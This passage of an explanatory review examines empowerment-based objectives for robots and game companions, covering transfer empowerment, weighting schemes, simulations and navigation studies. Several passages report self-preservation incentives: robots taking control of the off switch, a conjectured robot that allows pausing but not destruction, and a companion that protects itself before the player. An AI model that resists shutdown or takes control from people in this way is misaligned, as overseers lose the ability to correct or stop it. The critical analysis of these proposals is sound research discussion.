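Human empowerment gives the robot in the corridor no reason to come back once it is three cells away. Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment partly to keep the robot available. This measure rewards "operational proximity", their term for being in a position where the person can affect the robot. A robot can have this without being physically close, for example if it is at the far end of a hall but can see the person and responds to them.

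Suppose the person can stay put or step north, south, east or west. A robot elsewhere on the open floor copies each move and senses its own position. It ends up in one of five places, depending only on what the person did, so transfer empowerment is 2.32 bits. If the robot ignores the person, transfer empowerment is 0. If it copies correctly 80% of the time and otherwise makes one of the four wrong moves at random, transfer empowerment is 1.20 bits.

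The measure rewards consistent reactions, whether or not they are obedient. A robot that always steps in the opposite direction also scores 2.32 bits. A robot that stops when someone raises a hand, and otherwise carries on with a fixed job, scores only 1 bit even though it obeys its only command. Salge and Polani answer that people can learn how a consistent robot reacts and then use their own movements as simple commands. However, the measure still does not favour useful responses over consistent but unhelpful ones.

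van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, acknowledge the same limit. They added transfer empowerment to an ordinary task reward when training pairs of simulated agents to cooperate. The transfer term encouraged each agent to react to its partner, and they relied on the task reward to select reactions that were any good.

### Two routes from the person to the robot

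A person's action can affect the robot's sensors directly, as when the person pushes the robot or walks close enough to trigger its safety stop. It can also affect them through the robot's own behaviour, as when the robot detects a person's moves, copies them, and then senses the result. The robot can strengthen this indirect route by changing how it reacts, so a robot that maximises transfer empowerment has an incentive to become more responsive.

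van der Heiden and colleagues isolate the route through behaviour. They measure the capacity from one agent's action to the other agent's next action, instead of to its sensors. Pushing a robot across the room then counts only if the robot acts differently afterwards.

Transfer empowerment can also run from the robot's actions to the person's sensors, and this too can keep a robot near a person. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used it for a computer-controlled video game character that is supposed to help the player. For real robots, Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction. In the robot-to-human direction, the route through behaviour would depend on how reliably the person reacts to the robot. The robot cannot redesign those reactions, and people should not have to adjust themselves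 to raise a robot's score.

They also object that control over any one thing is limited. Suppose a person and a robot can both switch a lamp. If the person's command always decides, the person has 1 bit of influence over the lamp and the robot has none. If the robot's command always decides, the reverse is true. If a coin toss decides whose command counts, and neither can predict the other's command, each has only 0.19 bits. A robot rewarded for its own influence on what the person perceives has a reason to take control of the lamp, while a robot rewarded for the person's influence has a reason to leave the lamp to them.

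*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions, and proves a related limit. Over the same period, an agent's empowerment and plasticity cannot add up to more than a bound set by the number of steps and the number of possible actions and observations. If two agents perceive only each other's actions, as in a simplified game of poker, one agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment, so the bound limits their total influence on each other. The theorem concerns the influence a particular pair exercises, and the two can still take turns influencing each other. A person and a robot in a kitchen also perceive much besides each other, so the theorem does not determine how they should divide control.

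Choosing the human-to-robot direction removes only one incentive to take control from people. If the robot's sensors register the lamp, robot empowerment still rises when the robot takes control of it. This matters most when people and the robot share control of the robot's own off switch.

### What the sensors leave out

The choice of sensors determines which abilities the robot protects. Suppose the person in the corridor carries a remote control for a lamp, and at each step can stay, walk either way or press the button. If the robot's model of the person's senses includes both position and lamp, 8 readings are possible after two steps: 5 positions with the lamp as it was and 3 with it switched. Human empowerment is then 3 bits. If the robot breaks the lamp, only 5 readings remain and empowerment falls to 2.32 bits. But if the model includes only position, empowerment is 2.32 bits whether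 the lamp works or not, so the robot has no reason to be careful with it.

Guckelsberger and colleagues modelled a player who could perceive whether the game was running, lost or won, and a companion who could not, so losing counted as a distinct outcome only for the player. Salge and Polani suggest that evolution may have removed senses that are irrelevant to an animal. Robots usually have more sensors than they need, so engineers must choose those connected with abilities worth preserving.

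Sensors also determine whether human and transfer empowerment differ. If the person and the robot both sensed everything, the two values would be identical, because the same actions would lead to the same readings. If the person sensed everything the robot sensed and more, human empowerment would already include the person's influence on the robot, so transfer empowerment could never exceed it.

Real people and robots have different bodies, so they perceive the world differently. A designer can easily give every agent in a simulation the whole state of the world, so this difference has to be created deliberately. In their continuous simulations, Salge and Polani let each agent sense only its own position. They want to keep the measures separate because they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

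Later work does not always make this distinction. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes the robot and the human with a joint state and trains the robot to increase the influence of the human's actions on that state. The robot could increase that influence by giving the person access to more of the world or by reacting to them more consistently.

### How much each measure should count

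The robot needs a way to choose when the three measures favour different actions. Under a strict ranking with human empowerment first, even a tiny gain for the person would override the other two measures, so the robot would drive off a ledge to raise the person's empowerment by a thousandth of a bit. Treating small differences as ties would help, but somebody would have to decide what counts as small.

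The alternative is a weighted sum:

score = w_H · E_H + w_T · E_T + w_R · E_R

E_H, E_T and E_R are the human, transfer and robot empowerment that the robot expects after an action, and the w's are their weights. Guckelsberger and colleagues used a sum of this kind, with transfer running from companion to player. They weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, transfer at 0.3 and the companion's own empowerment at 0.2. They found these values by experiment and warned that the values might not work in another game. They proposed either tuning the weights through automated play or using a strict ranking, which Salge and Polani rejected a year later.

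The weights given to the three measures can change what the robot does even in a simple case. Suppose a robot can see a person's hand signals only from the next cell of the corridor, and would answer each of five signals with a different arm position. If it stands in that cell, it blocks the corridor, and human empowerment is 1.58 bits and transfer empowerment is 2.32 bits. If it waits further away, they are 2.32 bits and 0. Assume robot empowerment is the same in both places. With weights of 0.5 for human empowerment and 0.3 for transfer empowerment, blocking the corridor scores 1.49 and waiting further away scores 1.16. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, waiting further away scores higher, at 1.86 to 1.73. The theory gives no reason to prefer either pair of weights.

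The totals also depend on how finely each party's sensors are modelled. If a seven-jointed robot arm with three options per joint senses every joint, it loses 3.17 bits of empowerment over a single step by holding two joints rigid. At a weight of 0.2, this loss comes to 0.63. Blocking one side of the corridor reduces the person's empowerment by 0.74 bits, which comes to 0.37 at a weight of 0.5. Because the robot's weighted loss is larger, it would stay and block the person if it had to hold those two joints rigid to get out of the way. An engineer who added joint sensors to a robot would have to set the weights again.

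The designer chooses even the sign of each weight. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) uses the same approach to create video game enemies that maximise their own empowerment while minimising the player's.

### One measure over a long horizon

Salge and Polani looked for a trade-off that did not depend on arbitrary weights. They returned to their thought experiment about scratching one person to save every robot on Earth. Over a few seconds, the scratch may reduce human empowerment more than losing the robots would. Over years, losing the robots reduces it far more, partly because rebuilding them would take a great deal of work. Human empowerment alone might therefore justify the scratch if it is measured over a long enough horizon.

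Salge and Polani suggest that people build robots to increase their own options. A responsive robot extends what a person can do, and a robot that preserves itself can keep doing so. On this view, transfer empowerment and robot empowerment are short-term substitutes for long-term human empowerment. They conjecture that a robot that maximised only human empowerment, over a long enough horizon, would become responsive and self-preserving.

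A robot could have a reason to preserve itself even when its own empowerment is not part of the score. In a small example, a locked door keeps a person in a room of 9 cells, and a robot needs ten steps to open the way to another 9. If the robot looks five steps ahead, its destruction doesn't reduce the person's empowerment. If it looks thirty steps ahead, its destruction leaves the person with 9 cells instead of 18, a loss of 1 bit of empowerment, so it has a reason to stay intact.

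The 2017 paper neither proves this conjecture nor tests it in simulation. A test would require a lot of computation because the horizons are long. Long horizons also hide short-term differences, so in the two-room example a robot looking thirty steps ahead would give the same value to a person beside the open door and a person in the far corner. Salge and Polani's open-loop formula also leaves out how the person would respond to the robot as it acts, which matters more over a long period.

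The closest later work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), uses a different measure. It proposes a robot that maximises people's long-term power, based on how many goals each person could reach and how reliably. The robot's own survival is not part of the objective. From simplified models and informal arguments, Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to follow instructions and protect itself, and usually to let people pause it but not destroy it.

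This resembles what Salge and Polani predicted, but it does not confirm their conjecture. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for goals and human mistakes, and they argue that a robot maximising channel capacity would behave differently. For example, it would have no reason to ask someone to confirm an order they might have given by mistake. Their 2026 paper contains no experiment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same kind of objective, reports one learning experiment in a simulated grid world and calls for tests in large environments with real people.

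## What do the simulations show?

Most of the evidence behind the 2017 proposal comes from computer simulations. In the single-agent studies and a dungeon game, researchers observed simulated agents that used empowerment to choose their actions each turn. Salge and Polani's own pictures of a robot near a person are weaker evidence because they show only how much empowerment each position would give.

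### Balancing without a reward

Empowerment's clearest successes are in balancing tasks. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) simulated a pole attached at one end to a motor. Holding the pole out level takes 9.8 newton-metres, but the motor could supply only 5, so the motor had to swing the pole back and forth to build up speed. The controller had an exact model of the physics and five motor settings to choose from, but no goal. It looked three steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, and at every step it chose the setting that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

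The pole swung up and stayed up. Near the top, a slight push determines which way the pole falls, so the motor has more influence over what happens next than when the pole hangs down. For comparison, Jung and colleagues used a conventional optimiser to raise the pole as quickly as possible, and it moved the pole in nearly the same way. Later work got the same result with other methods of estimating empowerment. The controller in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) learned to swing a pendulum up reliably, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) reports success with a single pole, a double pole and a pole on a cart.

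Jung and colleagues also simulated a bicycle that falls over unless a controller balances it. The controller could shift the rider to either side, turn the handlebar either way or do nothing. Once the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees, it counted as fallen and every action had the same result, so empowerment was zero. They tried 143 combinations of starting lean and tipping speed, and the bicycle stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of them. In many of the failures, no controller could have kept it upright.

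The hardest task involved a two-part robot that resembles a gymnast on a bar and can bend only at the hips. The robot swung up into a handstand and stayed there. But one of its three actions was a balancing routine that the researchers had designed for the handstand, so they had partly built the final position into its options. In each experiment, they also used the shortest horizon that produced the effect they wanted, and they set the noise by trial and error.

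In these experiments the agent knew the physics in advance. In another test with the pole, it had to learn the physics as it went, and it settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RMAX, which also had to discover what the task rewarded and used a cruder kind of model. Once it had learned, RMAX did the task slightly better than the empowerment agent.

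These tasks all suit empowerment, because the main danger is falling over, which takes away options. Jung and colleagues point out that an agent maximising empowerment would not hold the pole at a slant if that were the task.

### Agents that rebuild their world

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* tested agents in a world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. An agent could walk, pick up one block at a time, put it down or destroy it. Before each move, it used a perfect model of the world to simulate 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions, and counted only how many different positions of its own they ended in.

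Three agents with different bodies started in identical small worlds, which looked different after 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the blocks to build a kind of staircase. A flying agent cleared blocks away because they only got in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly left the ground alone, since it could not have got out of a hole.

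The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each body would have in a world that another body had shaped. Agents that could climb or fly had more empowerment in the worlds they had made than in each other's. A home robot that maximised only its own empowerment might similarly rearrange the furniture to suit its wheels or arms and leave a person with less room to move.

In another world, a stream of lava cut each agent off from most of the ground. Touching lava made all further movement impossible, so empowerment fell to zero there. Nearly all the agents promptly placed a block over the stream and crossed, although they had no rule for building bridges. Carrying a block gave an agent more options than carrying none, and placing it over the lava gave it even more, so the agent could find this solution by choosing the next state with the highest empowerment at each step.

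In the last experiment, lava spread across the whole surface. The agents ignored it at first, because it blocked few of the positions they could reach. As it came closer, most put down a block and stood on it. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 runs, which is the closest any of these studies comes to reporting a survival rate. But the agents did not always find a good solution. Some just stood on a single block, while those in caves had more room to move. An agent's solution depended largely on chance in the early sampling.

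### Maps of a robot near a person

To make the maps in their 2017 paper, Salge and Polani placed a simulated person in a room and calculated one of the three measures for each position the robot could take. Brighter areas have higher values, so a robot that followed the map would move towards them.

One pair of maps shows robot empowerment when a safety mechanism switches the robot off near a person. The person's possible movements over the next three steps come from 2,000 random trajectories. The maps differ only in the robot's model of the person, which is vague in one map and more accurate in the other, where it predicts movement towards the upper left. With the better model, the dark area of low empowerment around the person shifts in the direction of travel and its edge becomes sharper, so the robot can stay closer behind the person without losing empowerment.

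A robot loses empowerment near people partly because it is uncertain what they will do. Suppose someone is standing in a doorway, and a robot waiting there can either stay put or try to go through. If the person steps aside half the time and the robot cannot predict when, its empowerment is 0.32 bits. If the robot could predict when, and the person behaved the same way, it would have 1 bit whenever the person was about to move and 0 bits otherwise, an average of 0.5 bits.

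In 2013, Salge, Glackin and Polani had already found the resulting tendency to avoid unpredictable people. It could be a serious fault in a robot meant to help people, since a small child or someone with an unsteady walk may be both hard to predict and in particular need of help. Salge and Polani also expect a robot that is still learning to be wary of people at first, so it would gather little experience of them. They suggest that such a robot would need a period of organised socialisation, much as a young animal does.

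Jung and colleagues had dealt with uncertainty in the opposite way. When their agent was unsure what an action would do, they raised its estimate of empowerment towards the highest possible value, which encouraged it to explore. This worked well for a pole on a motor, but it would make a robot near people approach those it understood least.

Another map shows how human empowerment varies with the robot's position. A laser blocks the person's way, but the robot can stop the beam with its body without being harmed. The map is brightest by the right-hand wall, where the robot would stop the laser and let the person past. It is dark close to the person because the robot would be in the way there.

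The rest of the map is flat because, when the robot is far enough away, its exact position does not affect what the person can do within the horizon. This means a robot that looked only one move ahead would have no reason to start towards the laser. The bright area also appears only when the person is already close to the barrier. The map therefore supports the claim that blocking the laser has a high value, but it does not show that a robot would get there in time.

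The two remaining maps show transfer empowerment from the person to the robot. In the first, the person can stop the robot by approaching and triggering its safety mechanism, which creates a slightly brighter ring around the person at the shutdown distance. A robot drawn to the ring would stay where the person could easily stop it. Robot empowerment also begins to fall there, so whether the robot stayed or left would depend on the weights given to the two measures.

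In the second simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is high wherever the robot has a clear view and is outside the shutdown distance, even across the room. Salge and Polani programmed the copying themselves, so the map shows where a responsive robot would stand if it maximised transfer empowerment. They did not use these simulations to test their further claim that a robot maximising transfer empowerment would become responsive on its own.

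### A companion in a dungeon game

Guckelsberger and colleagues let an agent act on a weighted sum of the measures. The agent is a player's companion in a simple game set in rooms and corridors, where characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. Enemies chase or shoot at the nearest opponent. The companion looks two of its own turns ahead, and in their version transfer empowerment runs from the companion to the player.

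In one scene an enemy is about to kill the player, and the companion shoots the enemy. It does this whenever the player's empowerment has a weight above zero, whatever the weights on the other two measures. If the weight on the player's empowerment is zero, the companion has no reason to help.

Originally, the companion protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health in points. In many games, a character with one health point left can do everything a healthy character can, so a wound does not reduce its empowerment until the character could die within the horizon. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the companion's model so that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. For a player with four health points who can either move or stay put, empowerment is then 1 bit at full health, 0.56 bits at three points, 0.32 at two and 0.14 at one.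 With this change, the companion also protected the player from non-fatal injuries.

Real injuries often reduce what a person can do, so the change is reasonable. But the designers supplied the link between injury and lost ability, and empowerment alone did not lead the companion to prevent minor wounds. A home robot would need a similar model of how burns, cuts and exhaustion affect people.

The corridor scene shows how the measures can conflict. A narrow corridor offers few places to go, so a companion that maximises only its own empowerment stays in the middle of its room when the player leaves. Adding transfer empowerment makes it follow, because it can affect what the player perceives only from nearby. With the standard weights, it follows the player as long as the weight on transfer empowerment is at least 0.3. The simulation used exactly 0.3, so a slightly lower value could have left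 the companion behind. Once nearby, it prefers the squares diagonal to the player, where it doesn't block the way.

The companion also tended to flee from the player, who carried a weapon. It treated every action the player might take as equally likely, including shooting it, so it rated standing in the line of fire as dangerous. Guckelsberger and colleagues then added what they call trust, which excludes from the companion's forecast any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment from above zero to zero. This assumption of goodwill made the companion less inclined to run away, and they consider some such assumption strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

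Salge and Polani suggest that a real robot could use the same assumption, so that it would deal with actual threats and stop guarding against every malicious or careless act. But people have accidents. If someone carries a heavy pan past a robot, the robot should allow for the chance that they will drop it, even if they mean no harm. Guckelsberger and colleagues also propose learning how often players take each action, which would let the companion discount unlikely attacks without ruling them out.

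In the final scene, separate enemies threaten the companion and the player. The companion first escapes its own attacker and lets the player take a wound. It then kills the player's attacker and later its own. If the player has only one health point left, the companion instead sacrifices itself to save the player.

Salge and Polani argue that the companion may serve the player by saving itself first, because the player loses a little health but keeps an ally. That is a fair judgement of the outcome, but the companion's forecasts covered only a few turns, so it did not reason about the rest of the game. It protected itself partly because its own empowerment had a weight of 0.2. The scene therefore does not support their conjecture that self-preservation would emerge from human empowerment alone over a long horizon.

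### Comparisons, repetitions and participants

The studies differ a good deal in how thoroughly they tested their results:

| Study | What the researchers observed | Comparison | Repeated runs | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Controllers acting in simulated physics | An optimiser and RMAX, both on the pole | 143 starting positions for the bicycle | None |
| *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* | Agents acting in block worlds | Different bodies, but no other method | About 50 with spreading lava, no deaths | None |
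| Guckelsberger and colleagues | A companion acting in scenes from a game | Versions with different weights or assumptions | No success rates | None |
| Salge and Polani | Values of robot positions | Two models of the person's movement | No trials of a moving robot | None |

None of the work on protecting people compares empowerment with another way of choosing actions. Only Jung and colleagues made such a comparison, and their agent had no people around it. A companion simply told to shoot anyone aiming at the player would also have passed the rescue scene. The block-world researchers accept that an ordinary learning agent would avoid lava if touching it carried a large penalty.

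The researchers favour empowerment because this one measure produced bridges, staircases and caves, whereas a penalty for lava would produce only avoidance. This is a good argument, and the range of behaviour in these studies supports it. However, the block world has no noise, so maximising the number of reachable positions would have led to the same choices. Those experiments therefore cannot show that information theory has any advantage over counting reachable positions.

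A claim to generality also needs tests on situations the designers did not have in mind. Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote scenes for each duty they expected of a companion, found faults and changed the model until it behaved well. They chose weights that worked in all of these scenes but did not try the finished companion in new ones. A summary of Guckelsberger's thesis, published by the Game AI Research Group (2020) at Queen Mary University of London, describes the studies of companions and enemies as "qualitative, observational vignette studies". These studies show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary game.

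### What the designers contributed

The designers never wrote an instruction to rescue the player or block the laser. In the rescue scene, applying the formula showed that shooting the enemy would keep the player's options open. But this worked only because the designers had supplied a lot of information about the situation.

The companion knew the fixed rule its enemies followed, which character was the player, and what the player could do and perceive. The robot in the laser scene had a model in which the beam stopped a person but not a robot. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work all this out from its cameras and could get any of it wrong. If it mistook the beam for a harmless light, its map would have no bright area by the wall, and the same formula would give it no reason to help.

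Designers also decided whose empowerment counted. Enemies in the dungeon have empowerment too, but the companion gives it no weight and kills them. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* turns the companion into an enemy by reversing the sign of one weight. The protective behaviour therefore comes from both a designer's decision to value one particular character and the formula used to calculate what this requires in each scene.

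### Protection in the eye of the observer

People who watch these agents readily attribute motives to them. In *Games that auto create content including non player character behaviour*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Salge says of the companion, "It wants to stay alive, it wants to help you". This description fits some of the behaviour better than the rest.

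The word "protection" fits the rescue scene quite well, although the companion's calculation contains no concept of harm. The calculation includes the player's options, which would disappear if the player died, and the companion stops helping if those options are given zero weight.

The description fits the corridor scene less well. The companion follows the player from room to room because of its influence on what the player perceives, although this looks like loyalty. Salge and Polani note that the companion can affect the player directly by blocking or shooting them, and it has to be close to do either. Its ability to hurt the player therefore adds to the score that keeps it nearby, but the weight on the player's empowerment discourages it from using that ability.

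In the lava world, the agent only ever chose the best next state, so the researchers warn against concluding that it had set out to reach the far side. The difference would matter if, say, the agent lost the block it was carrying. An agent with a plan to cross might look for another block, whereas this one would go wherever its options were greatest at that moment.

Players may not see the companion's behaviour as protective. Guckelsberger and colleagues quote a player from an earlier study of another game, who disliked a companion that headed for the exit before helping. Their own companion also puts its own escape first when the player risks only a wound. In future work, they planned to ask people how much they enjoyed playing alongside it and whether they still felt in control.

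## How has it fared on real robots and with real people?

In a real home, no designer tells a robot where people are or what they can do. So before it can compute someone's empowerment, it must detect the person, have some idea of what they can do and perceive, and predict what they would perceive after each action.

### What a robot must know about a person

A person the robot has not noticed adds nothing to its score, so if it misses a child behind a sofa, it has no reason to leave the child a way out. It will also keep a path clear for a coat stand that it mistakes for a person. Engineers cannot yet assume that detection will work, as Google DeepMind's warning about its own robotics model shows.

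The robot has a record of the commands it sends to its own motors and what its sensors register afterwards, but it has no such record for a person. It must infer from camera images which movements the person could make and what they can see, hear or feel, and a standard model of an adult body will be wrong for many people. For example, a robot that assumes everyone can step over a cable will calculate no loss of empowerment for a wheelchair user when it lays one across their path.

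Learning a forward model is also easier for the robot's own body than for people. The robot can try arbitrary movements and record the results, which is the kind of intervention that the definition of empowerment calls for. It cannot make people move at random, so it can only watch what they choose to do, and their choices depend on the situation. If everyone in a house steps aside when the robot approaches, the robot has no record of someone walking straight on, and no one can tell from its data whether it would have stopped in time.

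### How an untrained model distorts the result

Suppose a robot finds a new lamp with two buttons, one of which always turns it on and the other always off. The robot's true empowerment over the lamp is 1 bit, but it has to learn this by pressing the buttons. One simple way to estimate a probability from a few trials, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With that rule, the robot's calculated empowerment grows slowly, even though the buttons never fail:

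| Presses of each button | Estimated reliability | Calculated empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 bits |
| 4 | 83% | 0.35 bits |
| 8 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 0.92 bits |

After eight presses of each button, the robot calculates an empowerment of 0.53 bits. It would calculate the same value for a lamp it knows well that does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, because ignorance lowers empowerment just as real noise does.

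This can stop a robot from learning. If it can go either to the familiar faulty lamp, worth 0.53 bits, or to the new one, worth nothing so far, it will choose the faulty lamp every time, so it never presses the new buttons and its estimate of them never improves. For the same reason, a robot that maximises its own empowerment may avoid unexplored rooms or people it has rarely met.

A poor model also affects how well the robot protects people. A robot might see a resident go through a doorway eight times and stay put eight times, but see a visitor do each only once. If it applied the same rule to both, it would calculate 0.53 bits for the resident's choice and 0.08 bits for the visitor's. Standing in the doorway would reduce both values to zero, so blocking the visitor would lower the robot's score by less than a sixth as much as blocking the resident, although both people need the door equally.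 Visitors and people who move in unusual ways would get the least protection.

Part of the distortion comes from averaging over possibilities too early. Suppose the robot knows one button turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, but not which is which. If it averages the two arrangements, each button has a 50% chance of lighting the lamp, and the robot's empowerment is zero. If it computes empowerment separately for each arrangement, both calculations give 1 bit, and pressing either button once would show which arrangement is right. The second method needs a full calculation for every possible model, and its result includes control the robot lacks until it has tested a button.

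### A robot that follows a person

The earliest of these trials came from CORBYS, a European project that developed control software for robots working alongside people. In *CORBYS Cognitive Control Architecture for Robotic Follower*, Leu and colleagues (2013) used empowerment to plan the path of a mobile robot designed to follow a person. They tested whether software modules from several institutions could exchange messages and work together, so the results don't show whether people are safer with this kind of robot than with one that follows at a fixed distance.

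In 2017, Salge and Polani still listed implementing their proposal on real robots as future work. The navigation and assistance studies that followed used simulators, which supply the exact position and speed of every person, so these studies did not address how a robot would detect people.

### Robots in simulated crowds

*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* was an early attempt to train a robot on Salge and Polani's human empowerment. Researchers at BMW and the University of Amsterdam simulated a robot that had to cross a space shared with five people. The simulated people avoided collisions using ORCA, a standard method in which each party makes part of the adjustment.

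The robot learned from two rewards. The first gave it one point for reaching its goal, and subtracted a quarter of a point for a collision and up to a tenth of a point for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. The second, weighted three times as heavily, was an estimate of the people's empowerment. The researchers modelled each person's actions as a choice of velocity, and each person's senses as a grid around them that recorded who was nearby and how they were moving. The model left out furniture and other stationary objects.

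They compared the robot with four existing methods over 500 test runs. On the usual measures it tied with the best of them, SARL, a reinforcement learning method that learns which people in a crowd to pay attention to. Both robots reached their goal in 99% of runs, and their collision rates were 0.1% and 0.2%. The larger difference was in how the robots affected other people:

| Robot | Robot's travel time | People's travel time | Average distance from people | Jerk |
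|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human empowerment | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.43 m | 0.51 m/s³ |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.41 m | 0.77 m/s³ |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.85 m | 0.73 m/s³ |

Jerk is how abruptly a robot's acceleration changes, so a low value means smooth movement. The invisible robot served as a reference because people could not see it and so never made way for it. They took 9.1 seconds when unaffected by the robot, and were just as fast around the robot trained on empowerment. SARL had learned that people would get out of its way, and it arrived 0.3 seconds sooner while each person took 1.6 seconds longer.

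In one example run, SARL reached its goal after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had reached theirs. The empowerment robot waited for people to pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had reached their goals.

These results suggest that using human empowerment as an objective makes a robot less of a nuisance, at least in a simulated crowd. It is less clear that the robot needed information theory for this. SARL's reward did not include other people's travel time or the smoothness of the robot's movement. The researchers did not test a robot with a simple penalty for slowing people down, which might have done as well.

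They also asked 30 people to steer one of the figures in a simulator and rate the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The figure and the robot approached each other at right angles and had to cross in the middle. The robot trained on empowerment got the highest ratings, ahead of SARL and the invisible robot, and the differences among the three were statistically significant. However, the numbers reported for the statistical test suggest 30 ratings in total, whereas 30 people rating all three robots would have produced 90. Because the robot was simulated and posed no danger to the participants, their ratings reflect its social behaviour rather than its physical safety.

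### Empowerment as a yardstick

*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki et al., 2025) uses human empowerment to evaluate robots that had other objectives. Researchers often judge social navigation by whether a robot enters people's personal space, but that measure stays at zero until the robot gets too close and then jumps. Baddam and colleagues wanted a measure that changed gradually as a person's freedom of movement shrank.

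The experiment compared four ways of steering a robot, each in 500 simulated trials. The robot and several simulated people started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The first method drove the robot in a straight line at constant speed. The second used ORCA, with no extra safety margin. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with SARL and the other with the general-purpose algorithm SAC.

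People's calculated empowerment fell as everyone converged on the centre, rose again as they separated, and was lower in larger crowds. Average empowerment differed significantly between the robots, with SAC and the straight-line robot each differing from all the others. But a useful measure must also rank robots sensibly, and significant differences do not show that this one does. The fall in the centre reflects crowding among the people as well as the robot's behaviour, and the four methods differed only slightly in how empowerment changed with crowd size.

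A more serious problem, which Baddam and colleagues acknowledge, is that a robot with a low success rate can still have a high empowerment score. A collision ended the trial, and they averaged empowerment over the steps up to that point. The straight-line robot succeeded in only 5% of trials, ORCA in 46%, SARL in 44% and SAC in 99%.

Suppose a person has 2 bits of empowerment in open space and 1 bit while a robot squeezes past. If this takes 5 of a trial's 20 steps, the person's average is 1.75 bits. If the robot hits the person after 10 unobstructed steps and the trial ends there, the average is 2 bits, so the collision scores better. Anyone using the measure for safety would have to keep counting steps after a collision and give them a value that reflects the injury. Baddam and colleagues instead recommend reading empowerment alongside the success rate.

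Baddam and colleagues define human empowerment as a maximum over everything the person might do, but they train the network that represents the person's choices to imitate recorded actions. Their estimate therefore measures the influence people had while behaving as usual, not their potential influence. The simulated people could not report whether they felt free or hindered, and Baddam and colleagues leave that question to future user studies.

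### The robot's own room for manoeuvre

In *C-STEP*, Daudt and Redder (2026) test robot empowerment as a safety signal. The usual formula gives infinite empowerment in their setting, where movement is smooth and there is no noise, so they instead use the logarithm of the volume of space the robot could reach within a set time without hitting anything.

To estimate this volume, their software simulates many possible sequences of commands from the robot's current position and speed. A drone flying fast towards a wall can reach far fewer safe places than one hovering at the same spot, but a penalty based only on distance from the wall would be the same for both. They recommend setting the time limit to roughly how long the robot needs to stop from top speed. With a much longer limit, every simulated path might end in a collision, and a much shorter one would give the robot little warning.

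They multiply this measure by an ordinary reward for approaching a target:

reward = task reward × log(c × reachable volume)

The number c sets how cautious the robot should be. The reward turns negative when the reachable volume falls below 1/c, so a smaller c makes the robot demand more free space. (The paper gives this threshold as c, but the formula implies 1/c.)

In a simulated maze, a ball trained with the empowerment term took a longer, wider path than one trained on the ordinary reward, and collided less often. Daudt and Redder also trained simulated drones to fly past an obstacle whose width and position changed, and tested them on 100 layouts. The drone trained on the ordinary reward succeeded in 82% of layouts. Drones trained with the empowerment term succeeded in 89% with c at 10, 92% with c at 1 and 99% with c at 0.5. The most successful drone took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle,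 compared with 6.56 for the ordinary drone, but spent 86% less time within 10 centimetres of a wall.

Luck with the layouts is unlikely to explain a drop from 18 failures to 1, but luck in training could explain part of it. Repeated runs of the same learning method can produce drones of quite different quality, and Daudt and Redder report no significance tests. The ordinary drone was also a weak baseline, since it received no penalty for flying close to walls and learned to avoid them only because a collision ended the run.

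Daudt and Redder did not compare their method with other approaches to safe learning, such as control barrier functions, which define a set of safe states and use a controller that keeps the robot inside it. The empowerment term does not guarantee that the robot will stay in safe states, though engineers could combine the two methods.

The experiments involved no people and no physical drone. They support the link between robot empowerment and self-preservation, which Salge and Polani had proposed as a stand-in for the Third Law. A drone that protects its own room for manoeuvre will probably avoid people as it avoids walls, but that objective gives it no reason to preserve their room to move.

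### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An assistive robot usually tries to infer what a person is doing and then helps with that, but it may get in the way if it infers the wrong goal. A robot that uses empowerment can instead increase what someone is able to do without knowing what they want. There was already some evidence that people like having influence. Salge and Polani cite 2013 studies by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

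Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) developed this into a method of assistance in *AvE*. They illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers door B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

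They first tested the method on a grid with a simulated person, who headed straight for a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. A helper could move the blocks but did not know the goal. To estimate empowerment, it sampled 1,000 possible futures and counted the different outcomes. The researchers compared it with helpers that inferred the goal from the person's movements, over 100 trials with random goals. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets:

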